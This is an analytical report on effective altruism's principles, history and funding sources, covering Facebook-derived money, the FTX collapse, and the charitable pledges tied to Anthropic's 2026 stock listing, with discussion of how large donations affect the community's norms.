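# Effective Altruism After Its Commercialisation: Money, AI Companies and the Strength of the Community

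## What effective altruism is and how its community was built

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then acting on them. The name also refers to the people who take part, a loose international community with its own conferences, online forum, charities and career advisers. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines the idea and the community separately in *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*. The distinction matters in this report because a person can accept the idea without taking part in the community.

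Members of the community work on a range of broad problems, which they call "cause areas". Some pay for malaria nets, some campaign against cages for farmed hens, some prepare for pandemics, and a growing number work on AI safety, which is research and policy meant to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. Members call comparing these areas "cause prioritisation". The community formed in Oxford around 2009. Its members now cluster at elite universities in Britain and the United States and around the San Francisco Bay Area's technology industry.

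### The four principles

In 2024 Zach Robinson, then the new chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), listed four principles that he thought characterised effective altruism.

Scope sensitivity means that the number of lives saved matters, so saving a thousand is much more important than saving ten. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, without favouring people who live nearby or resemble the giver. This tends to lead donors to help people in poor countries, animals and future generations. "Scout mindset" is the community's term for trying to find out what is true, even when it would be more comfortable to defend what one already thinks. The last principle, recognition of trade-offs, means accepting that money and time are limited, so choosing one project means passing over another.

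Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded the American charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Its staff estimate what it costs to save a life through the charities they recommend. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500, and the Against Malaria Foundation's nets save one for about $5,500. A net costs only about $6, but most people who sleep under one would have lived anyway, so it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death. By these estimates, a donor with $38,500 could expect to save eleven lives through vitamin A or seven through nets.

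Scope sensitivity implies that, other things being equal, the donor should choose the programme that saves four more lives. Impartiality implies that it makes no difference that the donor will never meet the children. The donor faces a trade-off because the same $38,500 cannot fully fund both programmes. Truth-seeking complicates the choice. Both figures are averages for grants that GiveWell directed in 2022–2024, and the next dollar may do less good than the average dollar did. GiveWell's staff also rate the evidence for nets as "exceptionally strong" but the evidence for vitamin A as only "very strong", because the vitamin A results vary from study to study. A donor who cares a lot about certainty could reasonably choose the nets.

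GiveWell now directs most of its funds to programmes outside its four top charities. Those charities received about $124 million, or 29% of the funds it directed in 2025, according to its blog. The other 71%, some $303 million, went to other programmes, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*.

Comparing bed nets with vitamin A supplements is easy, because both prevent the deaths of young children and researchers have run many good studies of each. Comparing nets with campaigns against hen cages, or with AI safety, is much harder, because the outcomes share no common unit and nobody can run a trial of preventing an AI catastrophe. For such comparisons people in the community use looser tools, several of which appear in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles*. One is expected value, under which a 10% chance of saving 100 lives (ten lives on average) is better than a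 certainty of saving five. Another considers how many beings a problem affects, how few people already work on it, and how easily more work would make progress. These criteria often conflict, because big problems tend to already have many people working on them and neglected problems tend to be hard. CEA's staff say they are more confident in the four principles than in these tools or in almost any project that people pursue in the principles' name.

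These ideas resemble utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical essay published in Quillette in 2023, calls the greatest good for the greatest number a rough approximation of what many in the movement believe, but grants that EA is not exclusively utilitarian. CEA's staff list a focus on outcomes among their secondary principles and warn against reasoning that the ends justify the means.

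### From an essay to a community

The moral argument behind effective altruism is much older than its organisations. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and save the child, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer held that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help lessens this duty, so people in rich countries do wrong when they buy luxuries with money that could save strangers from famine.

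Following the essay's argument to the letter would require enormous sacrifice, and very few readers have done so. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, partly expected this, observing in the essay that what people are likely to give depends heavily on what those around them give and expect. Where a rich person who gives 5% of their income is considered generous, a proposal to give away half will seem absurd. This is a reason to want a community as well as an argument, since someone who reads the essay alone still lives among people who give little.

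Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, read Singer and decided in 2009 to commit a large part of his income to cost-effective charities. Friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, and that November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife Bernadette Young, a doctor in training, and Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. Its members make a public promise, now known as the 10% Pledge, to give at least a tenth of their income to the organisations that can use it best. A tenth is far less than Singer's principle demands, and a person on an ordinary salary can imagine giving it. Within a year 64 people had joined, with pledges worth $21 million over their lifetimes, according to Giving What We Can. The University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015) reported the thousandth member. By November 2026 there were 11,460 members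 and another 1,814 people on trial pledges of 1% or more, according to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*.

People could give their careers as well as their money. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd, a fellow student, gave a lecture on which careers do the most good. Several people in the audience changed their career plans and several asked the speakers to start an organisation, according to 80,000 Hours, the organisation they then founded. It is named after the length of a working life (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). In its early years 80,000 Hours put great weight on "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. From about 2015 its advisers turned towards jobs in research, advocacy and policy.

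The term "effective altruism" comes from the name of a charity. By the autumn of 2011 the two groups wanted to hire staff and needed a charity to employ them. They also lacked a word for the sort of person they were trying to encourage. MacAskill complained in an email that October that the current term was "do-gooder". After weeks of brainstorming, fifteen options remained by Quillette's count, including Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network. Seventeen people voted in December, and Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. The founders meant the charity to be a legal shell with no public face.

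In March 2012, Kaufman (2012) was still considering names for the movement in *A Name for a Movement?*, including Smart Giving, Optimal Philanthropy, Efficient Charity and Effective Altruism. He added a note in February 2013 that the community seemed to have settled on Effective Altruism. Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism, also in 2013, which introduced the phrase to a much larger audience.

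A contributor to a futurist wiki had coincidentally used the words "effective altruism" in 2003, in a passage that ranked work on the technological singularity (the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours) above a donation to an AIDS charity. The Oxford groups soon merged with donors who followed GiveWell and with readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking with close ties to early research on the dangers of AI. Concern about AI was therefore part of EA long before the AI industry's money arrived, whatever effect that money has had on EA since.

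### What members do, and who organises it

Effective altruism has no membership roll apart from the list of pledgers. People belong by taking part, and CEA's staff picture them moving through an "engagement funnel" from first curiosity to high-impact work. A newcomer might read a few pages of the website, sign up for the newsletter or go to an introductory talk, then take a reading course online or with a university group. According to Robinson, the standard syllabus starts with global health and animal welfare, covers the long-term future and AI in the next three weeks, and ends with sessions on thinking for oneself. People who finish the course might go to an EAGx, a conference run by local organisers, or start writing on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion board.

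Admissions staff for EA Global, CEA's own conference series, weigh how well applicants understand the principles of effective altruism and act on them. Speakers at the first events under that name, in 2015, included Elon Musk. The 2025 London conference drew 1,596 people, the most ever, according to Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report* (2025).

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (2026) reports that about 14,500 people clicked a link in the newsletter during 2025 and about 2,900 attended an EA Global conference. To measure the most committed group, CEA's staff count people in recognisably high-impact jobs, whom they estimate at roughly 2,700. They concede that this leaves out people whose main contribution is their donations. The community began as a society of givers, but its central organisation currently tracks its most committed members by their jobs.

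The main organisations have fairly distinct roles. GiveWell finds charities worth funding. Giving What We Can recruits donors and runs a platform they can give through; nearly half of what its pledgers gave in 2025 went to global health. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, and since early 2025 it has put most of its effort into AI. CEA looks after the community itself. It runs the conferences and the Forum, handles press and communications, and employs a community health team to deal with interpersonal problems. In the year to June 2025 it also supported more than 100 university groups and funded 13 organisers of city or national groups.

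CEA's staff care about those groups because they bring people into the community. In *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk she gave as CEA's head of groups, McCurdy cites survey data in which university groups received more mentions than any other community-building effort. She was promoting groups to possible organisers, so her use of the figure is partly promotional.

For years, CEA, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours were part of one legal structure, Effective Ventures. 80,000 Hours left in April 2025.

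### Where the large money came from

Pledges from salaries could not have paid for all this. The first large donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, worked with GiveWell to set up the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It is the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours, and Robinson wrote in 2024 that most of CEA's funding came from it too.

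The next source of money was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known practitioner of earning to give, and the FTX Foundation made grants to EA organisations from 2021 until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The newest source is the staff and founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. In August, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) had described the coming AI listings as a windfall for a movement still recovering from FTX.

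Facebook had no particular connection with EA when it made Moskovitz rich, but FTX and Anthropic have had much closer ties to it. Bankman-Fried held EA ideas before he made his fortune. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls discussing which charitable causes could do the most good with Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, on a car journey when both were doctoral students. People in the community receive money from such firms, and some go to work for them.

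"Commercialisation" here means this growing reliance on money and careers from profit-making firms, not that EA sells anything. Earning to give always drew on commerce, but a movement funded by a few hundred donors in banks, software companies and hospitals does not have its budget tied to one company's share price, as it can when the money comes from a handful of very rich donors at one firm.

How strong is the community now that one of its commercial patrons is bankrupt and the staff of another are newly wealthy? And can people adopt the principles and act on them without a community?

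## Where the money comes from and how it reaches charities

Most of the large sums in effective altruism begin as shares in a technology company. The money usually passes through a legal vehicle that holds it, such as a foundation, and then a grantmaker whose staff choose which charities receive it. The donor can pause for years at several points. Money from Facebook has been reaching charities this way for more than a decade, while nearly all the money from Anthropic is still in shares.

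### Facebook shares and Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, when Facebook was close to listing on the stock market. This was early by the standards of the industry. Technology billionaires had mostly turned to charity long after their companies went public, often in retirement, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.)

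Good Ventures supplies the money, and the staff of Coefficient Giving decide where it should go. Pollard reports that since 2014 they have directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal causes, AI safety and the EA community itself. That averages roughly $670 million a year over about twelve years, though recent annual totals have probably been somewhat larger. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, put Coefficient Giving at about a tenth the scale of the Gates Foundation in 2025. He also equated $40 billion a year with five Gates Foundations, so a tenth of one would be about $800 million a year.

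Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff had already started several multi-donor funds in global health and economic development, and they wanted to distinguish the organisation from Good Ventures. Under the new name they set up separate funds for global health, AI safety, animal welfare and other areas, which outside donors can join, and they now advertise for donors giving more than $250,000 a year. Staff told Transformer that donors besides Good Ventures had given more than $300 million to their work on global health and wellbeing over the past few years. That is less than half of what the organisation grants in an average year, so it still depends mainly on one couple's fortune.

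Its staff acknowledged the drawbacks of this in an October 2025 post arguing that AI safety needs more funders. They said they held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money in the field and asked other donors to correct their blind spots.

A grant from Coefficient Giving may also pass through other organisations before it is spent. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell's staff then choose which charities receive the money. According to an article on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for global health passes through four organisations registered in London, New York and a suburb of Los Angeles. This is normal in international philanthropy. The same article cites figures from two American philanthropy bodies showing that only about 13% of grant money meant for international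 causes reached groups working in the country where they are registered.

Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that the couple had moved this stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but did not name the nonprofit. A nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the couple also funds research on the risks of what Anthropic builds.

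### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had each promised to give away 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei set out the promise in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences.

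Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 240 million each, according to figures that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took from the company's S-1 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At $83 a share, their holdings are worth $140 billion, and the 80% they pledged is worth $112 billion. This slightly overstates the total, because the founders must pay to exercise the options that make up under 1% of the shares. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to the pledge. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on 23 November, so the pledge lost almost $13 billion in two sessions.

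In March, Transformer had estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion, based on investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic in February and a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. The table compares the two calculations.

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $380 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Combined stake of the seven founders | 12.6% | 9.3% |
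| Value of that stake | $48 billion | $140 billion |
| 80% of it | $38 billion | $112 billion |

Anthropic's value rose almost fourfold, while the founders' combined stake fell by about a quarter. If they had still held 12.6% in November, the pledge would have been worth about $151 billion. Much of the fall is dilution, in which issuing new shares makes each existing share a smaller fraction of the company. Between May and June Anthropic sold investors preferred stock that converts into 776 million ordinary shares. It later put another 847 million shares into a charitable fund and issued more in the IPO. The Forbes figure was also an outside estimate, so some of the apparent fall may be a correction.

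Transformer also described $37.8 billion as nearly ten times the total that Coefficient Giving had ever given away. It was less than five times the $8 billion in Pollard's report, and the November figure is fourteen times that $8 billion.

The founders are not legally bound to give any of it. In its S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) lists charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds among the vehicles they could use. The 10% Pledge has no legal force either, but in both cases donors have made a public promise that they would be embarrassed to break.

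Outside observers disagree about how far these pledges can be trusted. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of EA, told Transformer that leading figures in the movement had already drifted from their values. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, said that the very rich tend to give little in the early years, partly because they are busy. He expected Anthropic's founders to follow through in the end, asking, "Leave your kid $14b?" Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of EA, also thought that Anthropic's employees would mostly keep their word.

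Two facts in the filing slightly support the optimists. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, worth about $380 million at the IPO price, though this is only about 2% of what he held. The founders can also give away nearly all of their shares without losing control of the company. A special share gives their joint holding company 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and each founder has a say in how it votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary voting shares they had at the IPO. Founders of other companies have often had to choose between giving shares away and keeping their votes, which is a reason to delay that Anthropic's founders do not have.

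### The company's fund and the employee match

Anthropic has also contributed shares of its own, putting 846.8 million, or 5% of the company as counted at the end of June, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, which would put the next addition at about $124.50 a share.

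The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a registered charity so that the fund could switch between kinds of giving, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political giving. American law requires a private foundation to pay out at least 5% of its assets a year, but the fund has no such duty because it is a limited liability company. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for spending.

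Employees can pledge shares as well, and about half of the staff do. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Valuing the shares at $95, TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to 1, which implies that longer-serving employees pledged roughly two-thirds of the employees' shares.

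Existing shareholders pay for this, since each matching share dilutes their stakes. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg described the cost as a surprise in the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors, where it appears as a non-cash expense.

The next table values all four sources of stock at the split-adjusted $58.90 that investors paid in the last private round in spring 2026, at the IPO price, and at the closing price on 23 November. The employee figures are based on TechCrunch's estimates.

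| Billions of dollars | At $58.90 | At $83 | At $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 50 | 70 | 74 |
| Employees' pledged shares | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Company match | 33 | 46 | 49 |
| Founders' 80% | 79 | 112 | 118 |
| Total | 176 | 248 | 262 |

TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments excludes the founders and uses a price of $95. Pollard's $112 billion covers only the founders. The two figures measure separate promises, so they don't contradict each other.

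### From a locked share to a grant

Very little of this wealth can be sold or given away yet. Most holders of Anthropic stock cannot sell for up to 180 days after the IPO, or until mid-May 2027, although the restriction could end sooner, once the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares before then either. The founders may have to wait up to a year, though some of their shares become available after around 180 days. Anthropic already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February.

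Once the restrictions on the shares end, many employees will probably put them into donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by a sponsoring charity, which takes a gift now and pays other charities later on the donor's advice. Anthropic works with Daffy, which provides these accounts. Suppose an engineer who joined early pledges 100 shares, worth $8,300 at the IPO price. The company adds 300, bringing the gift to $33,200. The engineer can claim a tax deduction for the 100 shares as soon as they enter the account and pays no capital gains tax on them. If the whole sum went to the Against Malaria Foundation, it could be expected to save about six lives, based on GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life.

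But the engineer has no deadline for sending it there. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and the firms that run them typically charge fees on the assets they hold, so they earn more when the money stays in the fund. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Fidelity, an investment company, has made more than $1 billion in revenue from its charitable arm over five years.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, called donor-advised funds "a scandal" and said that wealth advisers were marketing them to Anthropic's newly rich employees. Berger was less worried. He thought the average fund paid out around 20% of its assets a year, against about 5% for a typical foundation. At 20%, and with no investment growth, half the money would be gone in about three years. Reich accepted that the industry reports averages of 15 to 20%, but said it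 publishes no figures for individual funds, so a few people who empty their accounts quickly can hide many who never touch theirs. He expected young employees with demanding jobs to give slowly. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects them to give faster than earlier generations because they can already see what AI is doing, though he has a commercial interest in donor-advised funds.

### How much will arrive each year

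The most widely read forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 essay she estimated that the wealth of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, with an upper estimate of $100 billion. The lower figure would be a 6% increase on the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* summarises a Wired report with a forecast of $15 billion a year for Anthropic alone, which would raise American giving by about 2.5%.

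These forecasts multiply donors' wealth by the share they are expected to spend each year. Berger reconstructed Ransohoff's lower figure as about 10% a year of the roughly $400 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic. He thought both numbers were reasonable but very uncertain, since the wealth depends on the share prices of two volatile companies and nobody has seen a surge of this kind before.

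The 10% figure is the more questionable of the two. Reich said that even in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* reports that Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, puts the usual rate for the ultra-wealthy at 1.2% of their assets and doubts that $50 billion a year will be given. At 1.2%, Berger's $400 billion would produce less than $5 billion a year. Anthropic's donors would need to hold $1.25 trillion, more than four-fifths of the company's value, to give $15 billion a year at that rate.

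The comparison is a little unfair to Ransohoff, because Allardice's rate is a share of everything rich people own, whereas hers applies to money they have already set aside for charity. People who have promised 80% of their shares ought to give faster than the average billionaire, if they keep their promise.

If the founders fulfilled their pledge by putting their $112 billion into foundations that paid out the legal minimum of 5% a year, they would give $5.6 billion annually. That is about eight times what the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gives in an average year, though less than the Gates Foundation spends. At a payout rate of 1.2%, they would give $1.3 billion a year, twice Coefficient Giving's average. Even this pessimistic case would change the size of the field if much of the money went to the same causes.

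Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees grounds for both views. He told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he also thinks that people who made their money from AI feel both "extreme peril" and great promise, which should make them give more urgently than earlier donors did. Reich similarly said that someone who believes AI will end scarcity within ten or twenty years has a strong reason to spend now, because there may be less for charity to do later. If they leave the money in an account, they are not acting on their stated belief.

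Giving within the movement has already risen, though it is hard to say by how much. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Giving What We Can's donations totalled $1.2 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion in 2025. Its summary doesn't make clear whether these are annual or running totals. In either case, ordinary salaries cannot explain the increase of about $800 million. If all 11,460 current members earned $100,000 and gave a tenth, they would give $115 million a year. Unless the figures include pledges not yet paid, a small number of very rich members must account for most of the increase, so it is weak evidence of how many people are giving.

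### Spending money that has not arrived

Some organisations are already acting on the forecasts. Coefficient Giving's staff said they made a larger commitment to GiveWell partly because they expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones, at about $15 each, so it can reach more people if donations jump.

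Small donors can reason in the same way. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who took part in the 2012 debate over the movement's name and now directs a biosecurity project, argued that if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year, his own dollars are worth more to them this year, and he planned to give accordingly. The argument is sound if the money comes, but if it does not, donors and charities that brought their spending forward will have less left to cover the shortfall. Kaufman did not expect anyone to claw back donations already made, even if Anthropic's share price collapsed, because they would have come from legitimately earned stock, a protection that FTX's grantees had lacked.

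A larger problem may be finding enough places to spend the money well. Asterisk's editors wrote that the expected sums could fund a hundred GiveWells. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that studies poverty, reported that many people its staff met in the Bay Area were asking which organisations could absorb so much money. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

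### How much will go to EA causes

Anthropic's founders have not named the recipients of their donations, and the Public Benefit Fund has announced no grants. The gifts that Anthropic has announced so far look like those of a conventional large company with an interest in AI policy. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities, whose first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. At least one co-founder will also donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. An effective altruist might support some of these, but none is a typical EA cause.

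*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) compares Anthropic's fund with the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October. The foundation holds a large part of the wealth behind the $37 billion forecast, and Berger said it will not defer to Coefficient Giving at all. He expected some of the other donors to listen some of the time and others never to listen. Overall, he thought the degree of deference to existing organisations like his own would probably be "well under 50 percent".

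There are still reasons to expect EA causes to receive a lot of money. Several founders and many employees of Anthropic have ties to the movement, and more than 60 current and former staff have taken the 10% Pledge. Reich argued that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give highly effectively, within their lifetimes and without employing a large staff, which is difficult to do all at once. One solution is to give the money to an organisation that already has the staff, and he hoped many donors would do so. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation all offer this service to donors interested in AI safety. Reich also thought that donors who are still undecided should give a substantial share to GiveDirectly or a GiveWell-recommended charity rather than leave it in a donor-advised fund.

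Charities have to plan without knowing which of these things will happen. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into the welfare of wild animals, a cause that few donors outside EA support. He expects "quite a bit" of new money for animal advocacy, much of it from midsize donors, but told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

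## How large donations change a community's norms

Large donations let a community do more work, but they also affect who joins it, which projects get funding and what people are willing to say about the donors. Members of the EA community argued about these effects in 2022, while FTX's money was arriving, and again in 2026, while they waited for money from Anthropic.

### How frugality showed sincerity

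In the movement's early years, people who gave away a tenth of an ordinary salary or took badly paid jobs at charities were giving up money that an insincere person would have kept. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that the community had used frugality as a "hard-to-fake signal of altruism", but that this no longer worked. A reader quoted him in reply to Abraham Rowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), an EA Forum essay about what money was doing to the community.

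Accepting low pay can signal commitment. Suppose two people could each earn $100,000 a year elsewhere. One cares enough about a charity's work to give up $50,000 a year for it, and the other doesn't care about it. If the charity offers $60,000, only the first will apply, so applying is evidence of commitment. If it offers $120,000, both will apply, and the charity's managers must find another way to tell them apart.

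But low pay also turns away committed people. An engineer who could earn $400,000 at an AI lab might accept $200,000 to work on AI safety, giving up four times as much as the first applicant, and still refuse a job at $60,000. Someone with family money can take the same job with little sacrifice. A charity that raises its salaries therefore gains good staff but learns less about their commitment. Rowe would like charities to pay enough for people to save for retirement and have families, but he admits that this rule "just collapses" when they have to compete with the market, as AI safety organisations do with the labs.

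More money also lowers the standard for grants, and this is not always a mistake. A grantmaker with $2 million and a hundred applicants who each want $100,000 can fund only the best twenty. With $10 million she could fund all hundred, and she may be right to if the other eighty projects would still do some good. But once applicants notice that nobody gets turned down, they have less reason to prepare a careful case, and people who mainly want a grant have more reason to apply. James Özden, the reader who quoted Todd, said he had seen more organisations and individuals "functionally cosplaying" an interest in EA to improve their chances of funding.

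People who depend on a donor also have a reason to keep quiet about the donor's faults, even if nobody threatens them. Some Forum users say they choose their words carefully when writing about Open Philanthropy, because its staff could hold a grudge without the writer knowing. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, complained in reply to Rowe that people on the Forum tell critics to address only the argument and not mention that the person making it stands to gain. Another reader doubted that this happens often and asked for examples.

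### What happened with FTX

The FTX Foundation launched its best-known programme, the Future Fund, in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, such as AI safety and preparing for pandemics. By the end of June its small team, advised by Will MacAskill, had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, an average of about two awards a day.

The fund could move this fast partly because its staff let other people give away some of its money. According to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, the Future Fund pioneered "regranting", in which a donor gives individuals their own grantmaking budgets. These regrantors can find small projects that a central office would miss. But an applicant has to convince only one regrantor, who may be a friend.

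Rowe remembers that almost anyone could get a project funded in this period if they had "a pulse and sounded like an EA". A reader, Denkenberger, pointed out that this was true of only part of the movement. The Future Fund paid for long-term projects, while charities working on global poverty and animal welfare still had large funding gaps, as did some groups working on biosecurity and nuclear risk. Rowe agreed that he had overgeneralised. If large donations do damage a community's norms, the damage should be greatest in the causes that donors favour, and the FTX years fit that pattern.

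The money also reached politics quickly. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, ran in a Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. A political group financed by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, an extraordinary sum for a first-time candidate in a House primary, and he lost by a wide margin in May. Around that time Rowe drafted a Forum post warning that the campaign seemed "one negative news article away" from ruining EA's reputation, but he never published it. He doesn't say that he feared losing funding, and he recalls that excitement drowned out the people who did raise concerns. His silence is therefore better evidence that easy money changes a community's mood than that grantees are afraid of donors.

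FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, later testified that Alameda had taken about $14 billion of FTX customers' assets and repaid only some of it. She listed political donations among the uses of the money, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*. A judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and Ellison to two.

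Charities then discovered that they might have to return money they had already spent. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company recover some payments it made before it collapsed, particularly gifts, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. Oliver Habryka noted in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American arm of Effective Ventures, then still CEA's parent, had asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million. This was everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and returned about $1.7 million, or 40%. It may have spent another $0.6 million on lawyers, according to Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund and has a similar case.

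Some people returned money for moral reasons as well as legal ones. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a recipient with $6,000 left over from an FTX grant concluded that nobody could earn stolen money after the fact, and that it was best to return it to the victims or donate it.

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that, beginning in 2018, former colleagues from Alameda's early days had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and negligent. These colleagues did not say they had foreseen a theft on this scale. The law firm Mintz later investigated for Effective Ventures and found no evidence that its leaders had known of the fraud, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. Both accounts can be true, since a person can have good reason to distrust a donor without knowing of any crime. Still, the warnings should have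 led the movement's leaders to ask harder questions before so many charities came to rely on Bankman-Fried.

It is less clear that the money explains why they didn't. The theory predicts that beneficiaries will overlook a donor's faults, but FTX also deceived professional investors who had no loyalty to effective altruism and whose money was at risk. Weak governance probably contributed too. According to *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (Cotton-Barratt and rebecca, 2023), Effective Ventures' two charities had no chief executives until the collapse, and the heads of their projects reported straight to the boards. Effective Ventures later hired legal staff and checked its donors more thoroughly.

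### Rowe's essay and the replies

Rowe published his essay in May 2026, six months before Anthropic listed. He was leaving his job to start a charity focused on one narrow intervention. Every comparison he and others had made on paper suggested he would do the most good at the charity, but he felt the community kept signalling that he was making a mistake.

He gave several reasons for this. He had received offers of supposedly impactful jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world. He felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco, where people told him he could increase his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000 times. Many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. He also met newcomers who seemed to want to know him mainly for introductions to richer and more powerful friends.

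Rowe considered Anthropic a legitimate company, not another fraud. He described many of its staff as thoughtful and generous and expected the new money to do good overall, but he worried that community members were losing the habit of making hard choices. It would be "a glorious coincidence", he wrote, if the most enjoyable and prestigious job open to him were also the one that did the most good.

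He tested his motives by imagining the same jobs at his existing salary, or without the closeness to power, and found that they lost all their appeal. This is a good test for pay, since a salary does nothing for the people the job is meant to help, but it is less fair for power. If the point of a job is to influence an AI lab, taking away the influence also takes away the good the job might do, so even a completely selfless person would lose interest.

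The hardest reply for Rowe to answer is that his critics and friends may simply disagree with him about impact. A reader, Mjreard, suggested this and argued for debating particular projects rather than general impressions of the community. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years can sincerely advise a friend to move to San Francisco. Rowe had wondered whether he was just nostalgic. But sincere advice can still come from a group whose judgment is distorted. As another reader, Khullani, put it, institutions develop their own ideas of what is valuable, and the people inside them experience those ideas as natural.

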